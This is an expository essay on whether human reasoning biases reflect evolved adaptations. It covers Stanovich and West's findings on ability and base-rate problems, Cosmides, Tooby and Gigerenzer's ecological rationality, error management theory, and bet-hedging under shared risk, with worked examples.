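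The gardener neglects the number of plants that had no fertiliser and no flowers. On a task with the same structure, students who weighted the corresponding number more equally with the others tended to have higher ability, so the less able students behaved more as Anderson's model predicts.

These differences are between averages. Among students in the top quarter for ability, 55.6% still committed the Linda fallacy and 82.4% failed a selection task that didn't involve rule-checking, so the students can't be divided into clever people who follow textbooks and others who follow their genes.

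### Two problems on which the pattern reverses

In one reasoning problem, one person in 1,000 has AIDS, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't have it. People are asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has AIDS. Out of 1,000 people, the one with AIDS tests positive and so do about 50 of the other 999, so the probability is about 1 in 51, or 2%. This Bayesian answer combines the test result with how common the disease is (the *base rate*). Many people instead say about 95%, as if the base rate were irrelevant.

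Students who answered above 90% had higher ability than those who answered below 10%, whereas on the Linda pattern abler students should have been nearer to 2%. The same happened with a problem about a cab in a hit-and-run accident. In a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% Blue, a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab was Blue. Of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 Blue and wrongly call 17 Blue, so the probability that the cab was Blue is 12/29, or 41%. Students who relied mainly on the witness, and answered above 70%, had higher ability than those who answered near 41% or lower.

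Stanovich and West responded by doubting the textbook answer. They took from a 1974 paper by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky the idea that people who understand a principle better should be more willing to accept it. If the ablest students accept a principle, that supports applying it to the problem, and if they don't, it may be the wrong principle. Philosophers had argued for years about whether a base rate with no causal connection to the case, like the share of Green cabs, deserves the weight the formula gives it.

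This makes the conjecture about genes difficult to test. Able students who give the textbook answer count as having overridden a habit that served their genes, but if they give a different answer, the textbook answer may be wrong. A fair test would need an independent way to determine which answer serves the person and which serves the genes before anyone looks at the SAT scores.

Other explanations of the reversal don't require Bayes's rule to be the wrong standard. Kahneman, in his commentary, suggested that these problems are too hard for almost everybody. No one finds the Bayesian calculation intuitive, and a student who can't do it may choose between the two numbers on the page. The witness's reliability is the more plausible choice, and more able students make it more often. Ulrich Hoffrage objected to how Stanovich and West had sorted the answers. They counted any answer from 30% to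 70% on the cab problem as Bayesian, which would include a student who merely subtracted the witness's errors from the successes (80 − 20 = 60). On the AIDS problem, a student who repeated the base rate of 0.1% would also count as Bayesian. The "Bayesian" groups may therefore have contained many students who were not reasoning in a Bayesian way. Stanovich and West suspected this about the AIDS problem, and they found that the pattern partly reversed when they removed the confusing phrase "false positive rate". Until someone sorts the students by the method they used, the two problems are weak evidence against Bayes's rule and equally weak evidence about whose interests each mental system serves.

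Mike Oaksford and Jo Sellen gave people inferences such as "If you turn the key, the car starts; the key was turned; so the car started." This inference is logically valid, but most people know about flat batteries and empty tanks, and may hesitate to accept it. The people who drew the logical conclusions most reliably scored higher on schizotypy, a measure of traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia. Oaksford and Sellen concluded that if we judge answers by the traits of the people who give them, as Stanovich and West did with SAT scores, logic would be the wrong standard for "if" sentences. It is easier to conclude that a correlation with a desirable or undesirable trait cannot establish which answer is right.

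### What an SAT score measures

Several commentators thought the main correlations were almost inevitable. Ken Manktelow was not surprised that one set of reasoning tests correlated with another, since the SAT contains reasoning problems. Adam Goodie and Cristina Williams called the argument circular because people count as smart if they give the approved answers on aptitude tests, and those answers are then approved because smart people give them.

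The argument isn't entirely circular. Much of the SAT's verbal section tests vocabulary and reading, where nobody disputes the answers, and Stanovich and West point out that scores on such items would not be expected to correlate with giving the Linda answer if that answer were wrong. But the test may have something else in common with the puzzles. Jerwen Jou noted that both include wrong answers that look right at first, and a student who has prepared for the SAT has practised resisting them. Peter Ayton suggested that people with the right education or motivation will treat an ambiguous question as mathematics while others will treat it as conversation, which would mean that high scorers are people who recognise an exam question.

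The conjecture holds only if high scorers are better at getting what they want. Stanovich and West cite evidence that the abilities such tests draw on are associated with success at work and with avoiding harmful behaviour. This gives the conjecture some support, if we assume that people want what employers reward. David Hardman cited a less encouraging study of school-leavers choosing a college. Those who drew up more complex maps of the decision made no more successful choices and were no more satisfied with how they had decided.

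Later researchers have come closer to people's own goals by studying what goes wrong in their lives. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) reviews research in which poor performance on tests of decision-making predicted bankruptcy and other outcomes that hardly anyone wants. In one study, the tests predicted bad outcomes even after the researchers allowed for differences in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. Tests of rational thinking therefore seem to measure something that matters to the person and that intelligence tests partly miss.

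Burgoyne and colleagues then estimated how much rationality and intelligence overlap. They gave 331 people a selection task, a Linda-type conjunction test and two tests of base-rate neglect, along with ten tests of intelligence, memory and attention. They used a *latent-variable* analysis, which estimates what a group of tests has in common and sets aside the error specific to each test. Rationality and general intelligence correlated at 0.54, so they shared about 29% of their variation (0.54 squared). A common ability lay behind some of the rationality tests but not all of them, so the rationality factor was not entirely coherent. Some biases have little or no correlation with cognitive ability. Stanovich and West had found no link for the tendency to assume that others share one's opinions, and a negligible one for overconfidence. Later research found none for *myside bias*, the habit of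 judging arguments by whether they favour one's own side. If intelligence generally protected people from the habits of System 1, it should reduce these biases too.

### Overriding a first answer, or having a better one

The classic demonstration of override is an arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Because the arithmetic is easy, many psychologists took a correct answer to show that a person had noticed the tempting answer and stopped to check it.

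The study by Burgoyne and colleagues gives this picture some support. It included tests of attention control, the ability to keep to a goal when an automatic response gets in the way. In a typical test, an asterisk flickers at one side of a screen and the subject has to look the other way. Attention control correlated with rationality at 0.49. It also fully accounted for the link between rationality and working memory, so once people's attention control was known, the amount they could hold in mind did not help predict their rationality. It accounted for only part of the link between rationality and fluid intelligence. This is roughly what one would expect if the puzzles require people both to suppress a first response and to work out a better one.

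But successful reasoners who can suppress a wrong first response may not have had one to suppress. Wim De Neys and his colleagues test this by asking for two answers to the same problem. Subjects first give whatever answer comes to mind, under time pressure and often while remembering something else, so that they have little chance to deliberate. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they need to answer. Able reasoners often give the textbook answer the first time, whereas if success came from override, those who end up right should mostly start out wrong.

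A 2018 study by Valerie Thompson and colleagues, which Burgoyne and colleagues describe, also found that people with higher scores on a standard intelligence test were more likely to give correct intuitive answers. One explanation is that someone who has practiced enough probability problems may come to see without effort that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The ability to reason slowly could still matter, because it may be how the person acquired the quick response.

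These results weaken the idea that each system has its own client. If the same automatic system gives one person the popular answer and another the textbook answer, its outputs depend heavily on what the person has learned. An experiment by Denise Davidson, which Ralph Hertwig drew attention to, also suggests this. Davidson described an elderly woman with grey hair and wrinkles to children and asked, for instance, whether she was more likely to be an old person with grandchildren or an old person with grandchildren who also worked as a waitress. Of the seven- and eight-year-olds, 65% followed the rule that the broader description can't be less likely. Of the children four years older, only 43% did. The older children presumably knew more about what old people are supposed to be like, and answered wrongly because of it. Selection may have produced a mind that uses such knowledge, but the children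 had to learn what they knew about waitresses.

### Whether the conflict involves genes at all

Over and Evans had asked how System 2 could be an adaptation if it mainly serves the person, and they thought Stanovich and West's own findings made the question harder. Selection tends to spread a useful trait until everyone has it, yet these experiments show that people differ widely in how well they use System 2. This is a difficulty but not a decisive one, because everyone can have a trait that varies in quality. Nearly all humans can run, for example, but some run much faster than others. Kevin MacDonald and David Geary argued that able people pursue the same goals that selection gave everyone else, such as status and control over resources, but use more abstract methods. If they are right, high scores do not show that people achieve their own goals at the expense of spreading their genes,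 and high scorers may do better at both.

The experiments can't show which of these views is right, because the researchers measured neither of the quantities that are supposed to conflict. The results don't show how a student's answer to the Linda problem affects the student's number of descendants, or which of their goals it serves.

Suppose, though, that Stanovich and West are right about where the popular answers come from, and that selection favoured a habit of working out what a speaker means. When someone at dinner asks whether you can reach the salt, this habit leads you to pass it instead of just saying "yes". Passing it serves your goals, and the same readiness to cooperate presumably helped your ancestors pass on their genes. The habit leads to mistakes when a psychologist wants the words taken literally, because the setting has changed, as it did when the shop with twelve sweet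 things opened. This explanation doesn't require a conflict between what serves the genes and what serves the person. The same is true of looking at people with a rash before people without one, which is a good way to learn about plants but a poor way to choose among four cards.

A better test would use choices that affect reproduction. If System 2 serves the person's goals, whatever they are, then among couples who want no more children, those who reason better should have fewer unplanned ones. Among couples who want a large family and have equal means and health, those who reason better should come closer to having one.

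## Whether an adaptive design makes the person rational

Stanovich and West marked their students' answers by the rules of logic and probability, even where they suspected that selection had favoured the habit behind a wrong answer. Cosmides and Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, think this is the wrong way to mark an evolved mind. They argue that a choice is rational or irrational only in relation to a goal. Eating charcoal instead of fruit is foolish when you are hungry, but sensible when you have just swallowed poison. They conclude that, because the modern goals that formal methods serve did not shape the human mind, a psychologist judging how well some part of it reasons must first find out which problem that part evolved to solve and what information ancestral foragers had for solving it.

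### Minds in the conditions they evolved for

Colour vision shows why the conditions matter. A green car looks green at noon and at sunset, when the light is much redder, but it looks brown under sodium street lamps. Nobody concludes that human colour vision is defective, because it evolved under sunlight. Cosmides and Tooby think that percentages disrupt reasoning in a similar way, because foragers encountered individual trees rather than percentages. Someone who passes 50 trees with red fruit, 5 of them apple and 45 cherry, can see without any formula that a tree with red fruit has a 5 in 50 chance of being an apple tree.

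Samuels, Stich and Bishop report in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that a group of staff and students at Harvard Medical School were given a medical problem with the same numbers as the AIDS problem, and only 18% came close to the Bayesian answer of about 2%. Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the problem so that every figure was a count of people, and asked how many of those who tested positive would have the disease. This time 76% of their subjects got it right.

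Cosmides and Tooby also borrow an example from the study of foraging. A bird can feed at either of two patches that yield about 200 seeds a day on average, but one yields close to 200 every day and the other anything from 50 to 400. If the bird needs 100 seeds to live until tomorrow, it should choose the steady patch, but if it needs 300, it would starve there and should try the other. People choose in the same way when an experimenter tells them the minimum they need. Cosmides and Tooby think this explains why people gamble in the disease problem when they read about deaths and play safe when they read about lives saved. In their view, reading that 400 people will die makes people feel that they must save more than 200, so they gamble for the same reason as the bird that needs 300 seeds.

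The bird is less of a problem for expected utility theory than it may look. Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the variable patch yields at least 300 seeds on one day in three. A bird that needs 300 seeds to survive then has an expected utility of ⅓ there and about 0 at the steady patch. The theory doesn't require every seed to be equally valuable, and it would be a mistake to count them that way here.

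Gerd Gigerenzer also judges thinking by its surroundings. In his programme of *ecological rationality*, a heuristic, or rule of thumb, is rational insofar as it is "adapted to the structure of an environment". In his best-known example, the recognition heuristic, someone who has heard of only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, who are critics of the programme, report in *Can evolution get us off the hook?* (2014) that Americans did better than Germans at saying which of two German cities was bigger.

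Knowing less can sometimes make a person more accurate. Suppose a quiz covers ten cities and asks which is larger in each of the 45 possible pairs. A visitor has heard of five of the cities. In 25 pairs she recognises exactly one city. If famous cities tend to be large, picking that one might be right 80% of the time, giving her 20 correct answers. In 10 pairs she recognises both cities, and her limited knowledge is right 60% of the time, for another 6. In the last 10 she recognises neither and gets 5 by guessing. Her total is 31 out of 45, or 69%. A local who has heard of all ten cities can't use recognition to choose between them. If his knowledge is also right 60% of the time, he gets 27, or 60%. The visitor's advantage depends on the link between fame and size. If recognition were right only half the time, she would average 23.5 correct answers, fewer than the local's 27.

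### Good for the person, or good for the genes

"Adapted to the structure of an environment" is vague about which environment is meant and what the heuristic is supposed to achieve there. It could mean that the heuristic serves people's own goals in the settings where they now use it (the goal claim), or that it helped to spread genes in the settings where the mind evolved (the ancestral claim).

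The quiz results bear on the goal claim, since the contestants wanted to give correct answers and nobody measured their reproductive success. Several writers interpret the whole approach in terms of people's goals. *Heuristics as conceptual lens for understanding and studying the usage of bibliometrics* (2018), on using citation counts to judge research, warns that a heuristic that suits one decision maker may harm another, so its rationality depends on the person's goal in a given task. Polonioli (2015), in *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, agrees that psychologists should judge people by the goals they actually have. But he thinks the optimists have not shown that people usually do well by that standard, and he collects much evidence that people often fail, both in practical matters and in forming accurate beliefs.

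Other writers make the ancestral claim openly. DeKay, Haselton and Kirkpatrick hold in *Reversing figure and ground in the rationality debate*, a commentary on Stanovich and West, that the mind evolved to draw adaptive inferences, not logical ones. Brase (2014), in *The nature of thinking, shallow and deep*, defends a "deep rationality" whose standard comes from the selection pressures that shaped the mind. He introduces it with a story about a village idiot who always takes the nickel when people offer him a nickel or a dime, because he knows they would stop offering if he took the more valuable dime.

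The story shows that a choice can look foolish over one round and clever over many. Brase then lengthens the time scale until it covers human evolution, which changes whose gains are being counted. The man in the story collects the nickels himself, but over a thousand generations the gains from a habit go to other people, or to nobody in particular if the gain is only that some gene becomes more common.

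Cosmides and Tooby's argument similarly moves from a person's goals to a mechanism's function. The person who eats charcoal after swallowing poison wants to stay alive, and the charcoal serves that goal. A mental mechanism has a function but no goal, and the person may never have heard of that function and wouldn't care about it. So their examples support the goal claim, while their conclusion is about ancestral design. Stanovich and West have no reason to dispute the goal claim where it is true. Their argument that the standard must match the entity is directed at anyone who uses the ancestral claim to defend the person's rationality.

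### Why a bias towards alarm can pay

Martie Haselton, one of the three commentators, had developed *error management theory* with David Buss, which explains how selection could favour a habit that makes people wrong more often.

Suppose a forager hears a rustle in the grass and has to decide whether to run. If she runs and it was only the wind, she loses 1 unit of something she needs. If she stays and it was a lion, she loses 200. To keep the sums short, let the correct response cost nothing. If p is the probability of a lion, running has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1 and staying has an expected cost of p × 200. Running is therefore better when

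200p > 1 − p, or p > 1/201,

which is about half of one per cent.

If two rustles in every hundred come from lions, a forager who always runs makes more mistakes than one who never runs but loses only about a quarter as much. Over a hundred rustles, the first makes 98 mistakes and loses 98 units, while the second makes 2 mistakes and loses 400.

If the units measure fitness, this describes what selection favours. If they measure how much the forager minds each outcome, it is an ordinary expected-utility calculation, and running is the rational choice. Being eaten is bad on both measures, so the case is useful to Boudry and colleagues, who want to hold the measure of success fixed and vary only whether the person or natural selection explains why the behaviour fits how bad each outcome is.

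Two hypothetical foragers, Ada and Ben, both run whenever the grass rustles. Ada has inherited a tendency to jump to conclusions, and she believes each time that there is a 60% chance of a lion. Ben correctly believes that the chance is 2%. He runs for the same reason people wear seat belts, which is that he doesn't expect a disaster but avoiding one takes little effort. McKay and Charles Efferson argued in 2010 that psychologists can't infer a biased belief from biased behaviour, because many combinations of belief and caution lead to the same act.

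Changing the stakes can reveal the difference between them. Suppose Ada and Ben are on a high rock when they hear the rustle, so a lion could do them only 5 units of harm.

| | Expected cost of running | Expected cost of staying | What the forager does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, in the grass | 0.4 | 120 | runs |
| Ben, in the grass | 0.98 | 4 | runs |
| Ada, on the rock | 0.4 | 3 | runs |
| Ben, on the rock | 0.98 | 0.1 | stays |

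Ada's inherited belief does its work in the grass, but on the rock it makes her run when she would do better to stay.

### The locus shift

Boudry and colleagues give Ben credit for his caution because he formed an accurate belief and weighed the consequences himself. Ada's belief may have helped her ancestors survive, but that does not make it rational. They call it a *locus shift* to credit her with rationality because selection favoured her belief, because this treats a merit of the process that designed her mind as her own.

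They compare her with cicadas, some of which emerge every 17 years. Because 17 is a prime number, predators with shorter life cycles rarely coincide with them, but we don't credit the cicadas with working this out. Similarly, if a man believes that black cats bring bad luck, and selection favoured minds that see too many causes over minds that see too few, this explains his belief but gives no evidence for it, so the explanation doesn't make him any less irrational.

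Much of what people do is neither rational nor irrational. A fielder catches a high ball by watching it and running at a speed that keeps the angle of his gaze constant. Most fielders don't know that they do this, and they are poor at predicting where a ball will land if they have to stand still. Boudry and colleagues say that such a fielder is neither rational nor irrational because he follows the rule automatically. To call a person rational, they require only some grasp of the goal, the strategy and the reasons for expecting it to work. Someone who can say roughly why the more famous city is probably the larger one, and who stops relying on fame when she has a reason to, counts as rational even if she knows no statistics.

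The gambler's fallacy is Boudry and colleagues' main example of an evolutionary excuse. After a run of reds at roulette, many people think that black is due. Steven Pinker has argued that this would rarely be a fallacy in a world without casinos, since many natural events do become more likely the longer they have not happened. After five days of rain, a dry day may well come soon. Boudry and colleagues answer that it is still a fallacy in a world with casinos. They would forgive someone who guessed at patterns in the output of an unfamiliar machine. But an experienced gambler has enough evidence that past spins don't affect the next one, and other gamblers feel the same temptation and resist it.

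Some appeals to real surroundings still credit the person. Gigerenzer points out that doctors rarely see patients drawn at random from the population, because people go to the doctor when they have symptoms. A doctor who gives little weight to how rare a disease is in the population (its base rate) may therefore be reasoning sensibly. When experimenters let subjects draw the cases blindly from an urn, which convinced them that the sampling was random, the subjects did take base rates into account. This defence relies on what the doctors and subjects had reason to believe, not on their evolutionary history.

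### From beliefs to actions

Boudry and colleagues say that their main concern is epistemic rationality, which is about forming accurate beliefs, and not instrumental rationality, which is about choosing well in light of the beliefs one has. Running is the best thing Ada can do given her belief, even on the rock, so she is instrumentally rational. Her only fault is in what she believes. The same is true of a man who crosses the road because he is convinced that a black cat will ruin him.

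So the objection carries over to actions that selection has shaped without going through people's beliefs and goals, but not to every action that rests on a bad belief. Cosmides and Tooby discuss a possible case. In experiments with games like the prisoner's dilemma, many people cooperate with an anonymous stranger even though the experimenter has told them that they will play only once. With Andrew Delton and Max Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby simulated a population in which some pairs met once and others met repeatedly. The agents estimated from imperfect cues how likely a meeting was to be a one-off, and selection set how often they cooperated when they believed it was. When the gains from cooperation were modest, they evolved to cooperate in 70% to 90% of these cases, because being cheated once did them less harm than losing a long partnership. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that cooperating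 in such games is neither a mistake nor an irrational bias, because it is the choice that best promotes fitness.

Whether cooperating is a mistake for a particular player depends on her beliefs and goals, which the simulation leaves out. Suppose she cares only about her own money, cooperating costs her $1, and a lasting partnership would be worth $20. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that cooperating now will lead to one, she should cooperate, since the expected gain is 0.1 × $20 = $2. If she is certain that she will never meet the other player again, she loses $1 and gains nothing by cooperating. But if she also likes being generous to strangers, cooperating may be worth the dollar. The evolutionary history explains only why she feels inclined to cooperate.

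### Relying on a design one did not make

People don't have to understand their heuristics to be rational in using them, just as they don't have to understand an engine to be rational in driving to work. A fielder who has caught hundreds of balls has excellent evidence that running after them works, although he can't state the rule that guides his eyes and legs. His decision to run is rational, and he can take credit for it without taking credit for the design of his visual system.

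Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, in *Blame the Norm. On the Challenge of Ecological Rationality*, supply most of this reply themselves. Cosmides and Tooby had claimed in 1994 that specialised methods of solving problems can be "better than rational", since they succeed where general methods are slow or fail altogether. Boudry and colleagues object that in a trivial sense this can't be true. If a simple rule works better than an elaborate calculation by some agreed measure, then it is instrumentally rational to prefer the simple rule. They add that researchers need ordinary statistics to show that the simple rule works better, and to explain why. (One reason is that elaborate methods can mistake noise in a small sample for a pattern.)

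Boudry and colleagues also imagine an engineer who builds robots for a distant planet. She knows the conditions there, so she gives the robots a few simple rules that will work, which they follow blindly. Boudry and colleagues locate the rationality of those rules in the engineer's foresight. They recognise that the comparison with natural selection is imperfect, because selection has no foresight and produces only an imitation of rationality. So if the robots had evolved, they still wouldn't deserve credit for being rational, but there would be no engineer to credit instead, and we could say only that the rules work.

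Relying on an inherited heuristic is reasonable only while there is reason to think it works in the case at hand. Advertisers know that people trust names they recognise, and may spend money making a brand famous instead of making it good. In one experiment, people read a list of unknown names and a day later mistook some of them for the names of famous people. A shopper who knows how advertising works therefore has a reason to distrust her sense that the familiar brand is better.

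Philosophers known as reliabilists go further and drop the demand for understanding. As Samuels and colleagues summarise their view, a mental mechanism is rational if it tends to produce true beliefs and avoid false ones. The visitor in the city quiz would then deserve credit for her answers even if she had no idea why she gave them. But Ada would not count as rational on this view if she came to believe there was a lion every time she heard a rustle. She would be wrong 98 times in a hundred, and a mechanism that is usually wrong is unreliable even if it helps people survive and reproduce.

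They also have to say where a mechanism must be reliable. Samuels and colleagues use a distinction of Dan Sperber's between a mechanism's *proper domain*, the information that selection designed it to handle, and its *actual domain*, all the information that sets it off today. Expecting a change after a long run may be reliable for weather and useless for roulette. A judge who looks only at the proper domain can praise the mechanism, but the gambler is sitting in a casino, and it is his beliefs about the wheel that cost him money. (A similar view of action would give a person credit for acting on a disposition that usually serves her goals. Whether each single act then inherits the merit of the disposition is a separate question.)

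### How much of the dispute is about words

Samuels and colleagues think that most of the quarrel over human rationality is an illusion. Kahneman, Tversky and their followers showed that many judgments about probability break the rules, and the evolutionary psychologists showed that many do not, but these findings are compatible. The quarrel seems deep because writers on each side have attacked the other side's sweeping statements, such as that people are blind to probability or that cognitive illusions disappear.

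To check this, they separate people's judgments from the mechanisms that produce them and list four standards for evaluating them. A judgment or mechanism might conform to logic and probability theory, be accurate in its actual domain, or be accurate in its proper domain. A mechanism might also be the best one possible under its constraints. They find no combination of standard and thing evaluated on which the two camps really disagree about how rational people are.

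Their best evidence is Gigerenzer's work with doctors. He has taught them to improve their diagnoses by turning percentages into counts. This brings their answers closer to those that Bayes's rule gives, so their earlier answers must have been worse by that same rule. Gigerenzer therefore can't consistently deny that the doctors were making errors, since he offers to correct them.

Samuels and colleagues allow that the two camps have some real disputes, over whether a word problem has a single correct answer in probability theory, whether Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics are precise enough to explain anything, and what probability is. Gigerenzer has argued that a probability is a frequency in some class of events, so it is meaningless to speak of the probability that Linda, a single person, is a bank teller. If so, no answer about her can violate probability theory. Samuels and colleagues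 reply that the right response to a meaningless question would be "Huh?", and that people who rank the statements about Linda are still making some kind of error.

Their list omits Stanovich and West's question. All four standards concern the quality of judgments or of the mechanisms behind them, and none measures whether a person gets what she wants. The two camps could therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether success in spreading genes counts towards the person's rationality. That disagreement affects what advice to give. Suppose the gambler wants to keep his savings and asks whether he should trust his feeling that black is due. Pinker's point about the weather may explain why he has the feeling, but he should still be told not to trust it.

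## How risk shared by a whole lineage changes the best choice

The gambler who trusts his feeling about black has a false belief about the wheel, so his mistake is easy to identify. Selection can also favour choices that leave an individual with fewer offspring, without any false belief. This can happen when members of a lineage face the same good and bad years, because one bad year can then wipe out everyone who made the same choice.

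Imagine birds that nest once, either in a valley or on a plateau, and then die. They must pick a site before they know the weather. Each year is sunny with probability 0.75 and rainy with probability 0.25, whatever the year before was like. Rain floods every nest in the valley, and sun scorches every nest on the plateau.

| | Young in a sunny year | Young in a rainy year | Expected brood |
|---|---|---|---|
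| **Valley nest** | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| **Plateau nest** | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |

To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that each bird breeds without a mate and that its young inherit its way of choosing a site. Birds that share a way of choosing belong to the same *type*. The type that always nests in the valley has the largest expected brood, but the whole type dies out in the first rainy year.

### Growth over many years

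Expected brood size is a poor guide here because populations grow by multiplication. If one type leaves 2 young per bird every year and another alternates between 3 and 1, both average 2. But over two years the steady type multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the other by 3 × 1 = 3. Long-run growth follows the *geometric mean*, the nth root of the product of n yearly figures. It is 2 for the steady type and √3, or about 1.73, for the other. A single year with no young makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other years are.

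Now let a fraction f of a type's birds nest in the valley. If the type is numerous, it multiplies by 3f in a sunny year and by 3(1 − f) in a rainy one. After S sunny years and R rainy years, N₀ founders have this many descendants:

N = N₀ × (3f)^S × (3(1 − f))^R

In the long run, about three-quarters of the years are sunny. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the growth per year on a logarithmic scale is

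g(f) = 0.75 ln(3f) + 0.25 ln(3(1 − f)).

The slope of this function, 0.75/f − 0.25/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.75. The value of g is about 0.536 at that point, so the type multiplies by e^0.536, or 1.71, in an average year. The next table compares four types over a typical run of three sunny years and one rainy year.

| Share nesting in the valley | Expected brood | Descendants per founder after four years | Growth per year |
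|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 5.06 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 1.875 | 8.54 | 1.71 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 5.90 | 1.56 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

The 90% type has a larger expected brood than the 75% type, but after fifty years with the usual amount of rain it is only about a hundredth as numerous. In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) prove that in a broad family of such models, the numbers of every other type shrink towards zero relative to those of the type with the highest logarithmic growth.

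The always-valley type still has the highest expected number of descendants, even after ten years, when it is 3,325 per founder compared with 537 for the 75% type. But the 3,325 comes entirely from a 5.6% chance of ten sunny years in a row, which would leave 59,049 descendants. The other 94.4% of the time there are none. As the years pass, the expected number keeps growing, but the chance that any birds are left keeps falling.

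### Leaving the choice to chance

A type can get three-quarters of its birds to nest in the valley if every bird inherits the same 75% chance of nesting there. Cooper and Robert Kaplan called this *adaptive coin-flipping* in 1982. The genes set the probability, and some accident of development determines where each bird nests, so birds with identical genes can end up in different places. The split would not last if three-quarters of the birds inherited "always valley" and the rest "always plateau", because the first rainy year would wipe out the valley birds and the first sunny year the plateau birds. Kaplan and Cooper (1984), in *The Evolution of Developmental Plasticity in Reproductive Characteristics*, applied the idea to amphibians, whose eggs and clutches vary so much in size within one population that a single best average is hard to defend.

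In decision theory, the expected utility of a coin flip is a weighted average of the utilities of its two outcomes, so it can never exceed the better of them. Someone who ranks the coin flip above both the valley and the plateau violates the independence condition, which requires a person who prefers the valley to the plateau to also prefer it to a gamble between the two. Yet the coin-flipping type outgrows both types that never flip. Cooper's 1989 models depend on conflicts of this kind.

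### When each nest has its own luck

Suppose instead that every nest has its own weather, so one may be sunny while its neighbour floods. Each valley nest still has a 75% chance of sun, so about three-quarters of them succeed every year. A type with a fraction f of its birds in the valley multiplies by 0.75 + 1.5f a year. This is highest at f = 1, so "always valley" does best, multiplying by 2.25 a year. Even with only ten valley nests, the chance that all of them flood in the same year is about one in a million.

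In both worlds, a single bird that nests in the valley has a 75% chance of 3 young and a 25% chance of none, so it can't tell from its own odds whether the risk is separate or shared. Economists call the separate risk *idiosyncratic* and the shared risk *aggregate*.

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that when the environment varies, selection favours a type that is less averse to individual risk than to shared risk. This type may even choose a gamble that is worse by every individual's own preferences. Suppose the birds' world also has a wood, where each nest has its own 60% chance of raising 3 young and otherwise fails. The valley offers a 75% chance of 3 young, so it *stochastically dominates* the wood, and every expected-utility maximiser that wants young prefers it. But if the valley and the plateau still share their weather, a type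 that always nests in the wood grows by a factor of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 a year, while no mixture of valley and plateau grows by more than 1.71. The best type sends five birds in eight to the wood and three to the valley, and grows by 1.89.

The result depends on what kind of shared risk the birds face. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, a later paper on the same problem, models births and deaths as continuous instead of yearly. It separates fluctuations in birth and death rates from disasters that suddenly cut the population. Expected utility theory can describe the best attitude to the fluctuations, but not to disasters such as a flood that destroys every nest in the valley.

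The economist Robin Hanson (1997) suggested in *Evolved Preferences* that Robson's result may explain why people worry more about war, plague or ecological collapse than about car accidents and heart attacks. That may be right, but fearing shared disasters more can be reasonable even without this evolutionary history. Suppose a town of a thousand people could face either of two risks this year. In the first, each person has an independent 1% chance of dying. In the second, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies together. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases, but someone who cares whether the town survives has good reason to dread the second risk more. Al-Najjar and Pomatto (2015) show that people who rank outcomes for a whole group can be sensitive to shared risk in this way and still satisfy expected utility theory.

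### Who is irrational?

Suppose a bird's inherited coin sends it to the plateau, and the bird knows the odds and wants as many young as possible. By nesting there, it gives up 1.5 expected young and gets nothing it wants in return. If the standard of rationality has to match the entity being judged, as Stanovich and West hold, this bird makes a mistake, even though its type would soon die out without birds that nest there.

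Even if the bird wants to have descendants in fifty years, it should nest in the valley rather than flip a coin, although coin-flipping types have descendants that far ahead and always-valley types don't. The bird makes only one choice, and its young will flip their own coins wherever they hatch. A valley nest gives it a 75% chance of having any young to carry on the line, compared with 25% for a plateau nest.

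The type has not reasoned well or badly, because it is only a collection of birds with the same coin, though we can call the coin well adapted to the weather. Cooper and Kaplan described the behaviour as a form of altruism because the plateau birds seem to give up their own prospects for the sake of their genotype. If they are right, shared risk gives Stanovich and West a clearer conflict between genes and individuals than most of their own examples do. The environment hasn't changed since the habit evolved and no bird has a mistaken belief, yet the habit that spreads the genes is bad for some of the birds that carry them.

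### Counting young as a share of the population

The biologist Alan Grafen denied that the plateau birds lose anything. In 1999, Grafen, in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, argued that biologists had been measuring success in the wrong unit. One extra offspring in a population of ten makes up 10% of the next generation, while a thousand extra in a population of a million make up only 0.1%. What an individual contributes to the distant future depends on its share, so its young should count for more in years when other birds have few. Expected relative fitness does this by dividing an individual's brood in each state by the average brood in that state:

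W = Σ p(s) × (own brood in s) / (average brood in s)

The arithmetic supports Grafen's claim. If 75% of the birds nest in the valley, the average brood is 2.25 in a sunny year and 0.75 in a rainy one. A valley nest therefore scores 0.75 × 3/2.25 = 1, and a plateau nest scores 0.25 × 3/0.75 = 1. The plateau bird succeeds a third as often, but when it does, its young make up three times as large a share of the new generation. If 90% of the birds nested in the valley, a valley nest would score 0.83 and a plateau nest 2.5, so the plateau would be the better choice until the valley's share fell back to 75%. The logic resembles that of the hundred animals at two feeding sites, except that here the crowding to avoid is in years when many other birds breed successfully.

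The same measure resolves the puzzle about the wood. When five out of every eight birds nest there and the rest nest in the valley, the average brood is 2.25 when it is sunny and 1.125 when it rains, and both sites again score exactly 1.

Okasha (2011) explains in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* how this can be consistent with Robson's result. Robson assumed that an individual's utility depends on how many offspring it has. The economist Philip Curry, building on Grafen, let utility depend on that number relative to the population average. With Curry's utility function, an individual who maximises expected utility makes the choices that selection favours, so those choices satisfy the axioms.

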